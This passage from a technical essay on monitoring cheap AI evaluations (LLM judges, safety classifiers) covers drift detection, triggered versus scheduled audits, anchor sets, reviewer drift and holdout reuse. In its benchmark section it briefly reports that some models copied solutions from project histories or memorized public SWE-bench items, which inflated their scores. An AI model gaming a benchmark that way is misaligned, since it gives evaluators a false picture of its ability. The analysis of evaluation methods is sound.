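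Request-and-reverify is hard to beat when the signal is perfect, because the team pays for one audit at exactly the right moment, but it can fail badly when the signal is bad. For audits at fixed intervals, the worst-case total of label costs and average error shrinks as drift slows, roughly in proportion to Δ^(1/4), as in the earlier section. Ginart and colleagues show in Theorem 4.1 that the worst-case total for request-and-reverify is a constant that doesn't depend on Δ, whichever signal the team uses.

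Slow drift can still add up to a large error. Suppose a judge's agreement with reviewers starts at 90% and falls by 0.05 points a day without changing the signal. After 800 days it is at 50%, and the team still believes it is 90%. If the drift is ten times slower, this takes 8,000 days, but over a long enough life the average error still approaches 40 points. Lowering the threshold until the signal always goes off doesn't help, because the team then pays for a label on every item.

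The theorem assumes that the system runs forever. In this example, agreement can fall by at most five points over 100 days, so a team that replaces its judge every few months faces much less risk from slow drift. The team still faces the risk of sudden breaks, which the theorem's assumption about Δ excludes.

### Lengthening the interval once the signal has proved itself

MLDemon, the method that Ginart and colleagues propose, starts from a schedule. It uses the signal only to postpone audits, and only after checking that the signal works:

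1. The team labels a batch of items and then waits for a fixed number of items before the next batch.
2. After each batch, MLDemon records how much the estimated accuracy has changed since the previous one and how much the signal has changed. It fits a straight line to these pairs.
3. At the end of each waiting period, it makes two calculations of how likely the last accuracy estimate is to be still close enough. One uses the age of the labels and the maximum speed of drift. The other uses the fitted line and the current signal.
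4. It combines the two, giving the second a weight that reflects how far the team trusts the signal in general. If the combined confidence is high enough, the team waits for one more item and MLDemon repeats the calculation. If not, the audit goes ahead.

If the signal doesn't predict changes in accuracy, the line fits badly and the team falls back on its schedule. MLDemon therefore never needs more labels than the schedule and has the same worst-case guarantee. In the best case, with a good signal and stable accuracy, it needs 23% to 47% as many labels when drift is slow. Ginart and colleagues show that MLDemon may stop requesting labels for good if the team sets its general trust in the signal too close to 1, which they call dangerous.

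The 2022 experiments used small classifiers on three data streams: an email inbox from the early 2000s, Australian weather records, and photographs of faces in which more and more people wore masks. At the same monitoring accuracy, MLDemon needed up to 40% fewer labels than a fixed schedule and about a third fewer than request-and-reverify. On the weather data, the signal was too unreliable to justify postponing any audits, so MLDemon behaved like the fixed schedule. On the face data, request-and-reverify missed the slow early decline in accuracy and requested labels only near the end, when mask-wearing rose sharply.

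MLDemon makes monitoring cheaper, but it can't schedule an audit earlier than normal. If a judge becomes unreliable the day after an audit and the signal detects this immediately, the team still has to wait until the normal interval ends.

### How much delay a trigger can remove

Cao studies the opposite use of the signal, which is to start labelling sooner. A monitor sees every input for free and may label a share b of items while the system is working normally. After a change, it may label as many as it likes. Cao proves that if the monitor decides when to label from its past labels alone, its worst-case delay in items is at least about

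log(A)/h + 1/b,

where A is the false-alarm threshold and h the evidence per label, as in the previous section. The first term is the familiar time to gather evidence, here for a monitor that labels every item, and the second is the longest wait for the first new label. A trigger based on the inputs can remove the second term, provided the harmful change also shifts the inputs.

If the judge's error rate rises from 10% to 20%, with A = 1,000 and a label rate of 1%, the bound is 156 + 100 = 256 items without a trigger and 156 with one. These first-order figures leave out smaller terms that may matter at this scale. The general version of the theorem requires A to be at least b⁻⁵, or ten billion at this label rate, so the figures show the size of the effect but are not forecasts.

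Both figures are far below the 15,600 items that the same detection takes if the team labels 1% of items throughout. Most of the difference comes from labelling more once there is some reason for suspicion, which a team can do without looking at the inputs. The trigger saves only the last 100 items, which the coding agent completes in under two and a half hours. It can save much more if the team has no labels between audits, because the wait is then up to 60,000 items.

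In practice, rules that rely on past labels do much worse than the bound. One surprising label is weak evidence, so these rules need several labels before they switch to intensive labelling. In Cao's simulations, their extra delay compared with labelling everything was 33 to 39 times 1/b. As the label budget shrank, the delay of the fastest such rule rose from 4,692 items to 20,601, while the input trigger's delay stayed near 1,300.

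Cao's trigger compares the average input in each block of items with the normal average. If a block's average is unusual, the monitor labels every item in the next block. The alarm depends only on labels, so a change in the inputs cannot raise it directly. The betting process from the previous section remains valid because the monitor selects each item for labeling before the result is known.

### Similar shifts with opposite effects

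Cao also tested the trigger on 2018 US census data, using an income-prediction model trained on people in California. The inputs from Washington, DC and from South Dakota differ from California's by a similar amount, but the model's error rate fell from 17.1% to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. A team that looked only at the size of the input shift would have had no reason to treat the two places differently.

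The next table compares three ways of deciding when to collect labels for the income model, with a normal label rate of 1%. It gives the average number of items from the change to the alarm. Each run ended 200,000 items after the change, and runs without an alarm count as 200,000.

| Labels bought because of | Harm that also shifts the inputs | Harm that leaves the inputs unchanged |
|---|---|---|
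| Unusual inputs | 1,063 to 2,030 | 136,060 (no alarm in 153 of 500 runs) |
| Past labels | About 3.5 times as long | 4,906 |
| Either | About the same as for unusual inputs | 9,614 |

The combined rule divides its budget between the two channels. It is as fast as the input trigger when the inputs change, and takes about twice as long as past labels alone when they don't. That delay seems acceptable, given how badly the input trigger does alone. On a second task, predicting travel times, with a label rate of 0.2%, the input trigger missed the hidden change in all 500 runs, while the combined rule missed it in 49.

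The input trigger is expensive when a shift is harmless. After the shift to DC, it requested labels for about 99.8% of items, because the inputs kept looking unusual and the budget applied only to normal conditions. If that happened to the coding team, which has 1,000 tasks a day and pays $80 per review, its bill would rise from $800 to almost $80,000 a day. Cao tried a version that resets the baseline for normal inputs after labels show that a shift is harmless. This reduced the labelling in DC once the monitor had adapted, but Cao tested it only on the income task.

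### Choosing which items to label

A team can also use the cheap evaluation to choose which items to label, for instance by sending reviewers the items on which the judge's scores seem least certain. Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, tested an established method of this kind. It sets each item's probability of being labelled by mixing, usually in equal parts, a constant probability with one that rises with the item's predicted error. On a post-election survey, they got slightly narrower confidence intervals by using the constant probability alone.

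They also prove that if the labelling probability may depend on past data but not on the current item, the best choice is the highest constant rate the budget allows. This is because the prediction errors contribute noise in proportion to 1/p, where p is the probability of labelling an item. If a team halves its labelling rate for half of the items and raises it by 50% for the rest, it collects the same number of labels, but the average of 1/p rises by a third.

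Choosing which items to label by their uncertainty can do better in theory, because it puts labels where the errors are. But on all four datasets that Sfyraki and Wang tried, the intervals were about as wide as those from labeling at an almost constant rate. This matches what Angelopoulos and colleagues found on their question-answering data.

These results assume that the data don't change over time. Triggers could still help when the data do change, because a label collected after the change is more informative than one from a stable period. For routine audits, the results suggest that a constant random sample is hard to improve on, and that a team should have evidence that its judge's uncertainty predicts mistakes before relying on it.

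### What happens after a trigger

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, Drift2Act, that chooses how to respond to possible drift as well as when to check for it. It monitors changes in a model's internal representation of its inputs, in its confidence, and in how well that confidence matches the labels received so far. Based on these signals, it decides how many labels to collect from a random sample of recent items, then uses them to calculate an upper bound on the current error rate. If the bound is below a set limit, the system keeps running with at most a minor fix, such as recalibrating the model's confidence. If the bound is above the limit, the system hands cases to people and schedules a return to an earlier version or a retraining.

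This design stays safe when labels are missing, because a window without labels has no useful upper bound on the error rate, and the system can't continue as normal without collecting some. If 10% of the sampled items are errors and the limit is 20%, a simple 95% bound needs about 150 recent labels to fall below the limit, and a bound that holds at all times needs more.

On a stream of microscope slides from different hospitals, Drift2Act had no violations of its error limit, at a total cost of 24.6 units. A version that chose its responses without the upper bound had seven violations, at a total cost of 18.7. Retraining on a schedule had nine violations, at a total cost of 41.5, and a monitor that raised alarms without acting on them had 46 violations. Results on two other streams were similar, though Lamaakal and colleagues give no intervals for any of these figures. The comparison is also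 a little unfair to schedules, because the scheduled method retrained even when it was unnecessary. A team that audits on a schedule and retrains only after a bad result would avoid much of that unnecessary retraining.

*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) covers both triggering an audit and using its results for repair. The paper uses Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier that decides whether a chatbot exchange is safe. Small models called probes read the classifier's internal state and estimate how likely each verdict is to be wrong. A CUSUM counts the verdicts that look doubtful and triggers an audit when there are too many. Sandoval and Topcu then use the audit's labels to retrain the probes, which can overturn the classifier's verdicts.

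The researchers tested the monitor by gradually mixing in a type of harmful content that the probes had never seen, raising its share from zero to 30% over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the share had reached 11.5%. By my calculation, about 420 of the new items had arrived by then. The monitor also raised an alarm in 14 of 90 runs without drift.

In a separate experiment with 100 episodes of drift, the team could make up to four repair attempts per episode, each using 300 labels. They used another 300 labels to check the result. This restored the earlier standard in 79 episodes, 64 of them at the first attempt, with a median of 600 labels in total. Allowing as many labels as the data could supply raised the number of restored episodes only to 87. In the other 13, more auditing didn't help, and the next step would have been to retrain the classifier.

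Some of the 79 episodes counted as repaired may have needed no repair, and others may have passed by luck. The new probes passed if the share of harmful content they caught was at most five percentage points lower than before the drift and the share of harmless content they blocked was at most five points higher. With 300 labels, the measured share of harmful content caught had a standard error of three to seven points. Only 44 of the 79 accepted updates caught more harmful content than the old probes did on the test items.

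### A direct comparison of triggered and periodic repair

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) has the best comparison of acting on a trigger with acting on a schedule. It studies a model that sorts messages by intent, handles the ones it is confident about, and passes the rest to a person. The model is supposed to be right in at least 95% of the cases it handles alone. In every version of the system, people checked a random 5% of those cases, so the experiment holds the audit rate constant and compares ways of deciding when to retrain.

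The triggered version retrained when the checks indicated at least a 99% probability that accuracy had fallen below 95%. The periodic version retrained every 3,000 items. A third version never retrained, but every 500 items it chose a new confidence threshold for acting without human review. The table gives the average penalty per item, counting 1 for each human review and 10 for each wrong automatic action.

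| Change in the data | Triggered retraining | Periodic retraining | New threshold every 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| New subjects | 0.764 | 0.720 | 0.668 |
| Two pairs of labels swapped | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.773 |
| New language, harmless | 0.402 | 0.466 | 0.413 |
| None | 0.433 | 0.482 | 0.442 |

The trigger lost money when something was wrong, although it saved money otherwise. After the two harmful changes, its first retraining typically came 1,924 and 2,792 items late. It had only about 25 checked cases per 500 items to work from, and it required strong evidence before acting. The trigger failed the success criteria that Brom and Weigang had registered in advance. Adding the cost of 50 reviews for each retraining made the differences after the harmful changes too small to detect.

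On real news headlines, the trigger looked better. Brom and Weigang used the five changes of year at which an unchanged model lost at least two points of accuracy. Triggered retraining had a cost per item 0.27 lower than periodic retraining, but the 95% interval runs from 0.58 lower to 0.04 higher, so the experiment doesn't establish that triggering reduces cost. Triggered retraining also had the lower cost at all ten changes of year, including the five they left out because the model had lost little accuracy.

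The third version, which follows a calendar, did best after the harmful changes, though the comparison with the trigger was not part of the registered test. It also used far more human reviews, with 302 and 572 per 1,000 items after the two changes, compared with 110 and 133 for the trigger. Its advantage may come as much from the extra reviews as from the regular timing.

### A scheduled minimum with triggers added

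A trigger can fail without leaving evidence. Sandoval and Topcu ran five longer tests in which one new type of harm followed another. After each repair, they added the latest type to what the monitor treated as normal traffic so that it wouldn't set off the same alarm again. In two of the five tests, a later type of harm raised no alarm. Without an alarm, the system ran no audit and so had no labels to show whether the new content was doing damage.

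*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a starker case. Its system chooses among several versions of an image classifier and buys labels only if they could change its choice. The researchers abruptly changed which labels were correct, without changing the versions' predictions. A selector that gave full weight to all its past evidence calculated that new labels were not worth buying, and its accuracy fell from 72% to 23%. Giving less weight to old labels brought accuracy back to 68%. In another experiment, the researchers set aside some labels for periodic checks and bought more after surprising results. After an abrupt change, this selector began choosing correctly again within ten batches in 92% of runs.

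There is a strong case for keeping some scheduled audits regardless of any signal. A good trigger lets a team space them further apart, by an amount that depends on the share of breaks it can detect. Suppose the coding team adds a trigger that leads to a full audit within two days of any break it can detect. The scheduled audits then only need to catch the hidden breaks, which the trigger can't detect, and by the square-root rule their best interval is 63 days divided by the square root of the hidden share. Without a trigger, the team pays $632 a day.

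| Share of breaks the trigger can see | Best scheduled interval | Cost per day before false triggers | Trigger pays if false triggers are rarer than one in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67 days | $612 | 980 days |
| 50% | 89 days | $507 | 160 days |
| 90% | 200 days | $308 | 62 days |

The figures are based on the assumptions that every audit detects any existing break and that a false trigger costs a full audit, or $20,000. A trigger that detects only a tenth of breaks is hardly worth having, because a single false trigger in two years would cost more than it saves. A trigger that detects half of them is useful if it produces fairly few false alarms.

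The team won't know in advance what share of breaks the trigger will detect, and overestimating it is expensive. If the team audits every 200 days because it expects the trigger to detect 90% of breaks, and the true share is 50%, it pays $660 a day, more than it would with no trigger. If it lengthens the interval only to 89 days, it pays $638 a day even if the trigger detects just 10% of breaks. Lengthening the interval moderately is therefore fairly safe, but dropping most of the scheduled audits is risky.

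Scheduled audits also show the team what its trigger misses, because each time one finds a break, the team can check whether the trigger had gone off. This evidence accumulates slowly. Even if the trigger has caught all of the first three breaks, the 95% lower confidence bound on the share it catches is only 37%. A team that audits only when triggered learns about false triggers but never about missed breaks, so it will overestimate the share of breaks its trigger catches.

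The team should leave triggered audits out when it estimates the judge's normal error rate, because they take place on unusual days and would make the average unrepresentative. Brom and Weigang had a similar problem with the cases their model passed to people, which were harder than average, and they used only the random checks to look for drift.

A triggered audit also needs a size limit. Cao's results for DC suggest that without one, a harmless change in the inputs can use up the year's budget. The coding team could sensibly start by auditing 250 random items from the days since the trigger. If the team finds no drift, it can accept the new inputs as normal, but it should keep the next scheduled audit on its original date.

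## When the full evaluation itself changes

An audit compares two measurements, and either may have changed. In the coding example, the gap grew from two points to ten because the reviewers accepted fewer items while the judge's pass rate stayed the same. The agent may have started writing worse code in a way the judge misses, or the code may be as good as before and the reviewers may have become stricter. Both would produce the same numbers, so to tell them apart the team needs something it knows has stayed the same.

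### Anchor sets

In *Who Drifted*, Li uses a strong judge as the full evaluation. For each combination of topic and scoring criterion, a betting process combines the strong judge's scores with the cheap judge's and raises an alarm if quality falls. A stricter version of the strong judge can set off this alarm even if the product hasn't changed.

Li therefore adds an anchor set, which people grade before monitoring begins. At regular intervals, the current strong judge grades one randomly chosen anchor again. Li subtracts the human score from the judge's score and compares this difference with the average difference across the whole set at the start. A second betting process raises an alarm if the difference rises or falls.

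Only a change in the judge can move these scores. If the product gets worse, new items get worse, but the anchors and their human labels don't change. A decline in the product can therefore coincide with an anchor alarm only by chance, and Li limits that chance to 10% for as long as the monitor runs.

The team could detect a change without human labels by comparing the judge's new scores with its old ones, but it needs the labels to find out whether the new judge is better or worse. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating language models, warns against using another model to decide this. Models that grade one another can become more consistent while moving away from human judgment, for example because they all prefer fluent answers to accurate ones.

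### Deciding which one changed

A stricter judge can set off both alarms, so Li uses a *guard window*. When the product alarm goes off, the team waits for a set number of further items. If the anchor alarm has gone off by the end of the window, the team blames the judge. Otherwise, it blames the product. The team mistakes a change in the judge for a change in the product only if the anchor alarm lags the product alarm by more than the window.

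Li tested this on two public datasets of about 1,500 items each, one of assistants' answers (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries of online posts (TL;DR). For each condition, Li simulated 60 random streams of 1,200 items, with any change occurring at item 300. In the main set-up, the strong judge scored 30% of new items and regraded one of 200 anchors at every fifth position.

The next table shows the results when Li lowered the judge's scores by 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale without changing the product. The guard window was 50 items.

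| Anchors | Dataset | Judge blamed | Product blamed | Typical delay of anchor alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, one at every 5th position | Answers | 60 of 60 | 0 | 120 items |
| 200, one at every 5th position | Summaries | 55 of 60 | 5 | 140 items |
| 50, one at every 20th position | Answers | 12 of 60 | 48 | 420 items |
| 50, one at every 20th position | Summaries | 2 of 60 | 58 | 440 items |

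The slow anchors needed about as many regradings as the fast ones (21 against 24 on the answers), but these came every 20 items instead of every five, and the product alarm had gone off long before they were complete. A team that trusted the verdict would have rolled back a working product in most of these runs, so slow anchors can be worse than none.

### Two real changes of judge

A shift of 0.25 is one step on HelpSteer2's five-level scale. For a subtler test, Li replaced the strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, as a vendor might do without notice. Average scores rose by 0.02 to 0.07 on eight of the nine criteria and hardly changed on the ninth.

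| Anchors | Regradings after the change | Detected, answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50, one at every 20th position | 45 | 7% | 7% |
| 150, one at every 8th position | 112 | 62% | 38% |
| 200, one at every 5th position | 180 | 100% | 83% |

With the largest set, detection typically took 500 to 550 items, or at least 100 regradings. With the smallest, only 45 regradings remained before the stream ended. Li varied the size of the set and the grading rate together, so these results don't show whether 50 anchors would be enough if the judge graded them more often.

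The 100% is weaker evidence than it looks. It probably includes two alarms that went off before the judge changed, since another of Li's comparisons gives 97% and seems to exclude such alarms. Li also scored each item only once with each version of the judge and drew all 60 streams from those stored scores, so every run tests the same version change.

The new judge was more lenient, and the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so this change could hardly have been mistaken for a decline in the product. In a harder test, Li kept the original model but told it to be strict, for instance by choosing the lower score when in doubt. Scores fell by up to 0.15 on the answers and 0.23 on the summaries. A team can easily cause such a change itself. Camuffo and colleagues found that small design choices, such as prompt wording or the choice of model, could shift results by 12 to 85 percentage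 points.

On the answers, the monitor returned a verdict against the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, in 18 with 150 and in 10 with 300. The product also got worse in half of these runs, but Li counts a verdict against the judge as the right one whenever the judge has changed. On the summaries, where the shift was larger, the counts were 5, 1 and 0. A wider window didn't reduce the detection of real product declines or add false verdicts against the judge. It only delayed the verdict, and the coding agent completes 300 tasks in about seven hours.

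Simpler alarms did badly on the same anchor scores. An ordinary z-test at the 5% level, repeated after every regrading, raised false alarms on 75% of the drift-free answer streams and 67% of the drift-free summary streams. Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM that Li calibrated on drift-free streams, kept false alarms to 8% for answers and 3% for summaries, but it detected the version change only 8% and 40% of the time, respectively.

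The main set-up cost about 0.64 times as much as having the strong judge score everything. The cheap judge contributed 0.125, the sample of new items 0.30 and the anchors 0.20. For the coding team, 200 regradings a day would cost about 31 cents at Li's prices, though code takes longer to read than the short texts Li priced. The human labels would be a one-time cost of $16,000, at $80 each.

### Using the strong judge more as evidence builds

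Li also tried to save money on new items by letting the evidence decide how many the strong judge scores. The probability of scoring an item is

π = π₀ + (1 − π₀) · min(1, W/A),

where π₀ is a minimum rate, W the current stake in the betting process and A the alarm threshold. Because π depends only on past results, the guarantee against false alarms still holds.

The test used a drift in the helpfulness of answers on creative topics, which the cheap judge couldn't detect. The table gives the share of runs in which the monitor missed the drift, and the cost as a fraction of the cost of full grading.

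| Items the strong judge scores | Missed | Cost with drift | Cost without drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| 20% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 28% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 10%, rising with the evidence | 53% | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The rising rate did almost as well as a fixed 20% for less money, especially while nothing was wrong. With a lower minimum of 2%, it missed 95% of drifts. On a more severe drift it missed 22%, against 12% for the fixed 20%. When it did detect the mild drift, it took about 706 items, compared with 327 if the strong judge scored everything. It was slow partly because stakes grow by multiplication, so the rate stays low until shortly before the alarm. With a threshold of 300 and a minimum rate of 10%, a stake of 30 raises the rate only to 19%.

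Rules that relied on the cheap judge's scores did worse. One detected every drift, but only by sampling so heavily that it cost 87% to 89% as much as full grading. Another never increased its sampling, because the cheap judge's scores were too generous to trigger an increase.

### What the anchors can miss

Li pools the anchors from all topics, so a change in the judge that affects only code, for example, would be harder to detect. The monitor also attributes the alarms to the judge whenever both go off close together, so the team won't learn from the verdict if the product also got worse that week. Li advises distrusting the product alarm until the team has set a new baseline for the judge.

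The monitor misses some product declines even when the judge is stable. The main setup detected 41 of 60 declines on the answers and 56 of 60 on the summaries, but almost none where the decline was in verbosity or complexity. Li does not claim the method is optimal, and tested it with only one stream length.

The simulation uses stored scores, so an unchanged judge always gives an anchor the same score and the baseline is exact. A real judge's scores vary from one call to the next, so a baseline from a single pass is slightly wrong. Over a long enough period, even a small error can cause the betting process to raise a false alarm. A team can reduce the error by grading the whole set several times at the start.

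Finally, the method assumes that the human labels are still right. If people's standards for a good answer have shifted, the anchors still show whether the judge has changed, but agreement with the old labels no longer indicates quality.

### When human graders change

People who grade AI output change their criteria partly because of what they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), participants added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. They had to grade some outputs to work out the criteria they needed for grading. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar behaviour and raises the question of how much of it is a real change of standards and how much is a reaction to the particular outputs. Either is a problem for an audit, because reviewers who have just read a run of unusual items may grade the next ones differently.

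School testing has dealt with this for decades. NCES, the US statistics agency that runs the NAEP national school tests, describes how it checks the people who score written answers. A second person scores a random sample of each question's answers, about 1,000 out of 20,000 in large assessments and 500 out of 2,000 in smaller ones. Supervisors also review about 5% of each scorer's work.

Double grading shows whether scorers agree with one another this year, but it can't detect a change they all share, because two scorers who have both become stricter will still agree. NAEP therefore also gives current scorers a set of answers from an earlier assessment and compares the new scores with the old. According to NCES, agreement between the years should be within 8% of the earlier agreement between scorers for questions with two or three score levels, and within 10% for those with four to six.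 Low agreement leads to an investigation. Agreement alone doesn't show the direction of a change, so NAEP's scoring system can also run a t-test on the average difference between the old and new scores.

The coding team could do the same by mixing old items into each audit without telling the reviewers which ones they are. These items and an anchor set for the judge together narrow down the cause when the gap on new work changes.

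| Judge's grades on old items | Reviewers' grades on old items | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The new work has changed in a way one of them misses |
| Changed | Same | The judge has changed |
| Same | Changed | The reviewers' standards have changed |
| Changed | Changed | Both have changed, so the old baseline is no use |

Human regrading is expensive, though. If reviewers change 12% of their verdicts by chance, they would need to regrade about 300 old items, at a cost of $24,000, to give the team an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift in their standards. If they regraded 25 old items in each of six audits a year, the team could detect a shift of about seven points by the end of the year.

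A check for drift in the full evaluation may find little. Measurement Inc., a company that scores school tests, describes a study of human scorers across several rounds of testing. Scoring was fairly stable in mathematics and became slightly stricter for short answers in English. For essays, it became stricter on some traits and more lenient on others. The combined effect on students' results was less than one point on the reporting scale. These scorers had detailed guides and training, so experts who review AI output with looser instructions may well drift more.

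A team can also correct for drift. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), people rated research ideas in two rounds, with some control ideas in both. If someone rated the controls half a point higher the second time, the researchers subtracted half a point from that person's new ratings of AI-generated ideas. This corrects for a rater becoming more or less generous overall, but not for a change of opinion that affects only the new ideas.

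### A benchmark that wore out

Even a benchmark with fixed questions and automatic grading can be affected by such changes. One example is SWE-bench Verified, whose automated grader METR compared with human maintainers. Experts selected its 500 software problems from a pool of 1,699, after three experts had reviewed each one. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it would stop reporting scores on the benchmark.

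The first of two faults OpenAI had found was that some tests rejected correct solutions, for instance because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. OpenAI chose these problems because they were hard for o3, so that percentage doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16%, were flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs the benchmark independently, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

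The flawed tests had been there since 2024. They did little harm while models failed most problems for other reasons, but they mattered more once the best score passed 80% and many of the unsolved problems were faulty.

The other fault got worse over time. The problems and their solutions are public, and models had seen some of them in training. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies for up to 15 turns per problem, and each model reproduced some original fixes or exact details of the problem text. A higher score could now come from memorization even though the questions and tests hadn't changed, so keeping the items fixed isn't enough if models can learn them.

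OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation on July 8, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. In between, it audited the benchmark. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that, among the 731 public tasks, an automated pipeline with a human check found 200 broken ones and engineers found 249. A separate audit in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* found that 15% to 24% of tasks were unsolvable.

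The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 200 tasks are broken, only 72.6% are sound, so at least 7.7 points of the top score came from broken tasks. The engineers counted more broken tasks, which raises that minimum to 14.4 points. Some of those passes may be due to tests that accept incomplete work, and others may be due to copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

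An evaluation can also change because its owner improves it. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded the software that gives models their tools and token limits on SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly. Comparing an old model's earlier score with a new model's later one would have overstated progress. Epoch AI retested key models and left the older results out of its default graph.

### Reusing audit items

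An audit shows a team where its judge disagrees with the reviewers, so the team will want to use those items to improve the judge. Once it does, the judge's agreement on those items is no longer a fair measure of its agreement on other items.

Suppose the coding team tries 20 prompts whose true rate of agreement with reviewers is 90%. On 250 items, the standard error is 1.9 points. If the prompts made independent mistakes, the best one would appear to agree about 93.5% of the time. Real prompts share many mistakes, which makes this bias smaller, but the bias can grow if the team uses each result to write the next prompt.

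Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) give an extreme example in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated 10,000 training items and 10,000 held-back items, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. It was right on more than 63% of the held-back items, although no classifier could be expected to exceed 50% on new items.

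Their remedy is the *reusable holdout*, an algorithm that stands between the team and the held-back items. For a judge, it would work like this:

1. The team tunes the judge on one set of reviewed items and never sees the held-back set.
2. For each new version, the algorithm calculates the judge's agreement with reviewers on both sets.
3. If the two figures differ by less than a threshold, which includes some random noise, the algorithm returns the figure from the tuning set. The team learns that this figure holds up, but almost nothing else about the held-back items.
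4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the held-back figure with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the team must collect a new set.

The number of versions a team can test this way grows exponentially with the number of held-back items, provided that the number of failures grows more slowly than the square of the number of items. Audits of ordinary size are too small for this guarantee. By the paper's formula, testing 100 versions to within ten points, with 95% confidence and a budget of one failure, takes about 1.4 million items. Dwork and colleagues don't intend these values for direct use, and in their experiment much looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 items.

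A simpler method from the same paper answers only "pass" or "fail" and limits the number of failures. Suppose the team has tested 19 versions and at most two failed. The answers could have come in 191 possible sequences (1 + 19 + 171), each leading to a particular 20th version. With 500 held-back items, the chance that they overstate a given version's agreement by ten points or more is at most e⁻¹⁰, which adds up to at most 0.9% over all 191 sequences. With 250 items the sum exceeds 100%, so there is no guarantee. If the team saw exact scores, there would be vastly more possible sequences. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also restricts the algorithm to yes-or-no answers, to test a much wider range of hypotheses.

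Most teams that audit regularly use new items each time, so they can release the items for tuning, but only after recording the audit's result and only if they never audit with those items again. Anchors are the exception because the judge has to grade them repeatedly. The team should keep them out of prompts, training data and public files for as long as it uses them.

### What a fresh anchor set can restore

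If reviewers label a new set of recent items by current standards, the team gets a baseline that nobody has tuned against. The team can then measure how well the judge agrees with reviewers now, and can again detect later changes in the judge.

Results on the new anchor set alone can't show whether the judge drifted before the set existed. If the judge agrees with reviewers on 90% of the old anchors and 84% of the new ones, the new items may be harder or the reviewers may have changed their standards. Having today's reviewers regrade some old anchors would help separate these explanations. So would having the old judge grade the new anchors, if the vendor still offers it.

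A comparison across the change also has sampling error. With 200 anchors in each set and the coding example's 10% disagreement rate, the difference between the average gaps on the two sets has a standard error of 3.2 points, even if the same judge grades both on the same day. The team therefore can't measure how much the gap changed across the switch much more precisely than plus or minus six points.

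NAEP faced the same choice when it redesigned its tests in 1984. According to NAGB, the board that oversees NAEP, the changes were so large that nobody knew whether the new results could be meaningfully compared with earlier ones. NAEP kept a smaller version of the old design running alongside the new one, and NCES still lists results from that series in 2023. When the writing test moved to computers in 2011, NAEP instead started a new scale, and NCES has no cross-year figures for that year's scorers.

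Running two complete sets for decades is more than most AI teams need. *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) favours small, continual revisions, which keep a test relevant without breaking the trend. A team with 200 anchors could replace the oldest 50 every six months and have the judge grade all 250 at each change. The 150 that remain show whether the judge's grading has drifted, and the new 50 bring in recent work. But because no anchor is more than two years old, if reviewers' standards change slowly, the labels will change with them. The team will notice this only if it also keeps a few old items for reviewers to grade again.

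## Auditing decisions made on the cheap evaluation alone

A team that trusts its offline score will want to release high-scoring changes without an *A/B test*, which gives the new version to a random group of users and the old version to the rest. Skipping the test saves time, but it was the team's only measurement of what those changes do for users. The team then measures the true outcome only for the changes it was unsure about.

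Schultzberg studies this problem using the customer-support agent from the first section. The judge's offline grades are the cheap evaluation, and an A/B test is the full one.

### What the score has to predict

A change's *score effect* is how much it raises the judge's score, and its *outcome effect* is how much it raises the share of problems solved. A team can safely release changes on the score alone only if score effects predict outcome effects across changes of the same kind. This requirement is called *trial-level surrogacy*, a term from medicine. A biomarker can correlate with survival across patients even if a drug that improves the biomarker doesn't help anyone live longer.

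Agreement between the judge and human graders doesn't establish that a change that raises the score also solves more customers' problems, because both grade single replies. Suppose one change makes a customer service agent check the customer's account before answering, and another makes it quote every relevant policy. Both might raise the share of correct replies by three points, and human graders might confirm every grade. But checking the account solves more problems, while quoting every policy makes replies longer, and customers may give up reading them and phone instead.

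Schultzberg proves that even a much stronger condition is not enough. In one constructed example, every change raises the score by one or two points, and within each A/B test the score accounts for the change's whole effect on the outcome. But in a random half of the tests, a higher score goes with a worse outcome. A team that knew a change's exact effect on the score would still face a 50% chance of making the outcome worse. The team therefore has to learn how effects on the score relate to effects on the outcome, using past changes for which it measured both.

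Noise makes the relationship between score effects and outcome effects look weaker than it is. In the study's main example, true score effects explain 60% of the variation in true outcome effects (R² = 0.6). Sampling error makes up a fifth of the variance in the measured score effects and half of the variance in the measured outcome effects, so the R² computed from a log of past changes is only 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that knows these error variances can subtract them and recover an R² close to 0.6.

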